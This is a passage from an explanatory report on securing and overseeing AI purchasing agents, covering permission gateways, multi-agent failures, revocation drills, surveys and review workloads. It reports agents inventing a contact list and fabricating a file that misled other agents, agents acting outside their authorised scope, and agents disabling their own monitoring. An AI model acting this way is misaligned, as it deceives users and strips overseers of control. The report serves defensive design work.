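The first two set-ups come from specifications and product documentation, not from audits of working systems. The third is an illustration that assumes the organisations share almost nothing, so its poor result is unsurprising. Surapani and colleagues attribute the main gaps to components passing each other a credential without a description of the task. In Bedrock, for example, a second agent works under the permissions attached to a role rather than a narrowed version of those the user delegated.

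They conclude that no deployment in the literature they reviewed meets all seven requirements across organisations, though an undocumented one might. For now, they suggest combining MCP's narrow scopes, a cloud platform's verified identities and managed logs, and an independent enforcement point. The purchasing company would still need its shared ledger for the budget, and its contract with supplier A would have to cover much of what the software can't.

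### Failures between agents

The stock, purchasing and supplier agents can each pass their own tests and still fail together if one writes "bearings needed Friday" and the next takes Friday as the day to place the order. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including agents withholding information and not asking for clarification.

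One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A test of o3 alone might have caught the invention, but it would have missed the effect of the shared file.

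Some failures come from the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them (45%), the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The purchasing system could have a similar fault if its software reported an invoice as paid after the payment sub-agent crashed.

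Short tests are also likely to miss errors that take time to appear. In Wang and colleagues' main sample of 95 failed runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and a visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the wrong information. Tests therefore need to check that an alarm leads to a correction.

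Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and limited actions in an isolated environment, then adding complexity. They also suggest introducing faults, such as missing sub-agents, late replies and contradictory tool results, to see whether the system contains or amplifies them.

Testing every combination of faults quickly becomes expensive. Suppose the purchasing system has six components, and each can work normally, reply late or give a wrong answer. That makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Because agents don't always behave the same way, the company might repeat each one 20 times, for a total of 14,580 runs. Testing only single faults and pairs is more realistic:

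1 normal case + 12 single faults + 60 pairs = 73 cases, or 1,460 runs

The company should judge these runs by facts such as the bank balance and the number of parts ordered. A language model is a weaker judge because it may share the agents' mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

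Supplier A's agent is harder to include. The buyer could simulate it with another copy of its own agent, but that copy would probably misunderstand fewer of the buyer's terms than supplier A's agent would. A joint test with supplier A would give better evidence. It should change the spending limit during a negotiation, since Reid and colleagues' hypothetical server purchase failed at that point.

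### Drills and measures

Passing an acceptance test once doesn't show that the layer will still work after six months of updates and staff changes. Regular drills can track five measures. The targets here are only examples:

| Measure | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke | From the manager's command to the last action that takes effect under the grant | Under 10 seconds in the slowest drill |
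| Share of actions traceable to a person | Traceable actions divided by all sampled actions | 100% of orders and payments |
| Share of actions recovered | Mistaken actions fully reversed or offset, divided by all mistaken actions | 90%, by number and by value |
| Time to settle a complaint | From the complaint to the remedy | 10 working days |
| False refusals | Legitimate calls refused, divided by all legitimate calls | Under 1% |

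For revocation, the slowest result matters most. Suppose 19 drills take two seconds each, but in the twentieth a sub-agent keeps using a saved token for 50 minutes. The median is still two seconds, although the sub-agent could have spent the whole budget in those 50 minutes. Some drills should also crash the purchasing agent and check whether its sub-agents keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an orchestrating agent also stop its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the stop signal never arrives.

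The traceability sample should come from invoices and bank statements, as in the acceptance test. Even if staff can trace all 100 sampled actions, the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 3%.

Recovery needs two figures, the share of actions reversed and the share of money recovered, because small successes can hide a large loss. If the company reverses nine mistaken orders of €50 but can't recover a payment of €2,400, it has reversed 90% of the actions but recovered only 16% of the money. An email that revealed a confidential drawing counts as unrecovered, whatever the supplier promises.

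Complaint times should include open cases. If a company settles five complaints in four days each and leaves a sixth open for 60 days, the average for closed cases is still four days. The company should also record how long affected people waited to learn of the agent's action.

Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always leave out false refusals. A gateway that refused every call would stop every attack, so the company needs to measure false refusals as well as the share of harmful calls that get through. Even a low rate of false refusals may lead staff to override refusals without reading them, because most refusals can still be mistakes. Suppose agents make 1,000 legitimate calls and two harmful ones in a month. If the gateway wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate calls and catches both harmful ones, ten of its 12 refusals are mistakes.

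Human reviewers need drills too. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known bad requests into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. The gateway must block these requests even if a reviewer approves them.

### Surveys of current practice

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do, making it the least-chosen option. The article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security company.

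Cequence, which sells security software for agents, sponsored a survey by Enterprise Management Associates of 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to TechInformed, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access; 29% said this had a measurable impact, and 36% said they caught it in time. Cequence reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with the minimum.

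Many companies may not know which agents they have. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 54% of organisations had 1 to 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The report, which the security company Zenity commissioned, also found that agents often exceed their intended permissions. In another 2026 survey, by the association and Strata, 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues, who cite that figure, warn that such surveys may reflect selection bias or commercial interests.

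These percentages are weak estimates of how common the problems are, because security companies benefit from alarming results and respondents are describing their own organisations. The more informative result is that, in both the Cequence survey and the one Zorz describes, respondents express general confidence but give less positive answers about specific controls. This is a good reason to measure revocation and traceability directly instead of asking managers whether they feel in control.

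### The layer as a target

The gateway holds the credentials that agents aren't allowed to hold. Someone who breaks into it could order parts as any agent. If the gateway also runs the log, they could write false entries too. Keeping the credentials in one place still makes sense because a company can protect one gateway better than dozens of agents with copied keys, but a single failure does more damage.

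The best defense is to divide the gateway's power. The company can keep the ordering and payment credentials in separate systems under different administrators. The bank can enforce its own list of payees and a daily limit, so a thief who controls the gateway still can't pay a new account. Outside witnesses can expose changes to old log entries. These measures don't stop a thief from placing bad orders with approved suppliers, but they limit the loss and leave evidence.

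Agents also threaten the layer. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Agents must therefore have no write access to any part of the layer, including its policies, code, alerts and stored logs.

A separate system should raise an alarm if the monitoring stops reporting. To check that agents can't tamper with the policy or the alerts, the acceptance test can use every agent's account to try to edit the policy and switch off an alert.

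### Failures that affect everyone at once

If every tool call passes through the layer, an outage stops every agent. Suppose an order requires the decision point, the gateway, the ledger and the log, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently. All four then work at once 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time, so the layer is down for almost three hours in a 30-day month, compared with about 43 minutes for a single component.

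Backup copies protect against hardware failure but not against a bad rule, because every copy loads the same policy. A mistaken edit could block all orders or, worse, allow them all. New policies should go to a few agents first, as new tool versions do, and staff need a quick way to restore the previous policy. The bank's separate limit would still apply if the gateway allowed too much. If the purchasing manager orders by telephone during an outage, someone has to enter the order in the ledger afterwards.

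An attacker might also cause an outage. Surapani and colleagues describe how someone could trick agents into making many borderline calls, each of which needs a slow, detailed check. Limiting each agent's calls and putting detailed checks in a separate queue would keep one compromised agent from blocking the others.

### An operator that judges its own disputes

The company runs the gateway, keeps the log and writes the policy. If it also decides supplier A's complaints, it can choose the evidence and gain from the result. A marketplace has a similar conflict when it earns fees from sellers and rules on buyers' claims against them.

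The contract can reduce this conflict by naming an outside decision-maker whose fee doesn't depend on who wins. Both sides should keep their own signed records, so neither has to rely on the other's log. For disputes too small to justify an outsider, the company could send a random sample of its rulings to an independent reviewer each year. If the reviewer overturns many more of the company's wins than its losses, the process probably favors the company.

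The same problem arises inside the company. The Illumio executive Zorz quotes argues that the business leader who approved an agent should be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief for the agent's limits. That division is sensible, but the person responsible for an agent shouldn't also judge complaints about it. A complaint about the purchasing agent, for example, should go to someone outside the purchasing department.

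### Human review at agent speed

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took about 33 seconds to judge a request on the clearest approval screen. At that pace, an agent that makes one call a second would keep 33 reviewers busy, even before approval fatigue set in, so adding staff is rarely practical.

Fixed rules have to settle most requests, and the number left for reviewers needs a limit. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. If a reviewer can properly judge 40 requests a day but agents send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches five days' work after ten days. Without a limit, the reviewer will be under pressure to approve faster.

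Slowing the agents loses some of the benefit of automation, which is acceptable when they add a supplier or pay a large invoice, but not when they look up stock. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving a share of decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to notice when an agent is wrong.

### Costs and delays

In earlier tests, checks against simple rules took milliseconds or less. Surapani and colleagues expect richer checks, which consider the purpose of the task and the source of each argument, to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If each check took 100 milliseconds, a job with 200 calls would take 20 seconds longer. That delay would hardly matter for a purchase that takes two days, but it might bother a person waiting for an agent to edit a document.

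One solution is to send routine calls through a fast check and unusual ones through a slow one. An attacker will then try to get past the sorting rule by making a harmful call look routine, so payments should always get the slow check.

The financial cost is a stronger objection. Suppose the layer costs €30,000 a year to run. The purchasing agent spends at most €120,000 a year, so protecting this one agent would cost a quarter of its budget. If 20 agents shared the layer, the cost would fall to €1,500 each. A small company with one agent might do better with a separate bank account that never holds more than €10,000, a person to approve payments, and a simple log.

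For one agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, Surapani and colleagues would also allow a simpler start that prioritises identity, runtime enforcement and audit, then adds the other four requirements as the system grows. A company that begins this way should repeat the acceptance test before it adds a sub-agent or connects to a supplier's agent.

The operator of a tool has to build detailed checks, but most of the benefit goes to the companies whose agents use the tool. According to Surapani and colleagues, the same split slowed the adoption of website certificates and email authentication. A large buyer can require these checks in its contract, while a small one may have to choose among the tools that already have them.

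Inside a company, a slow or complicated layer also makes developers more tempted to run unregistered agents. The company can test for this by timing how long a developer needs to connect a new agent properly. If it takes three weeks, some developers will probably skip registration.
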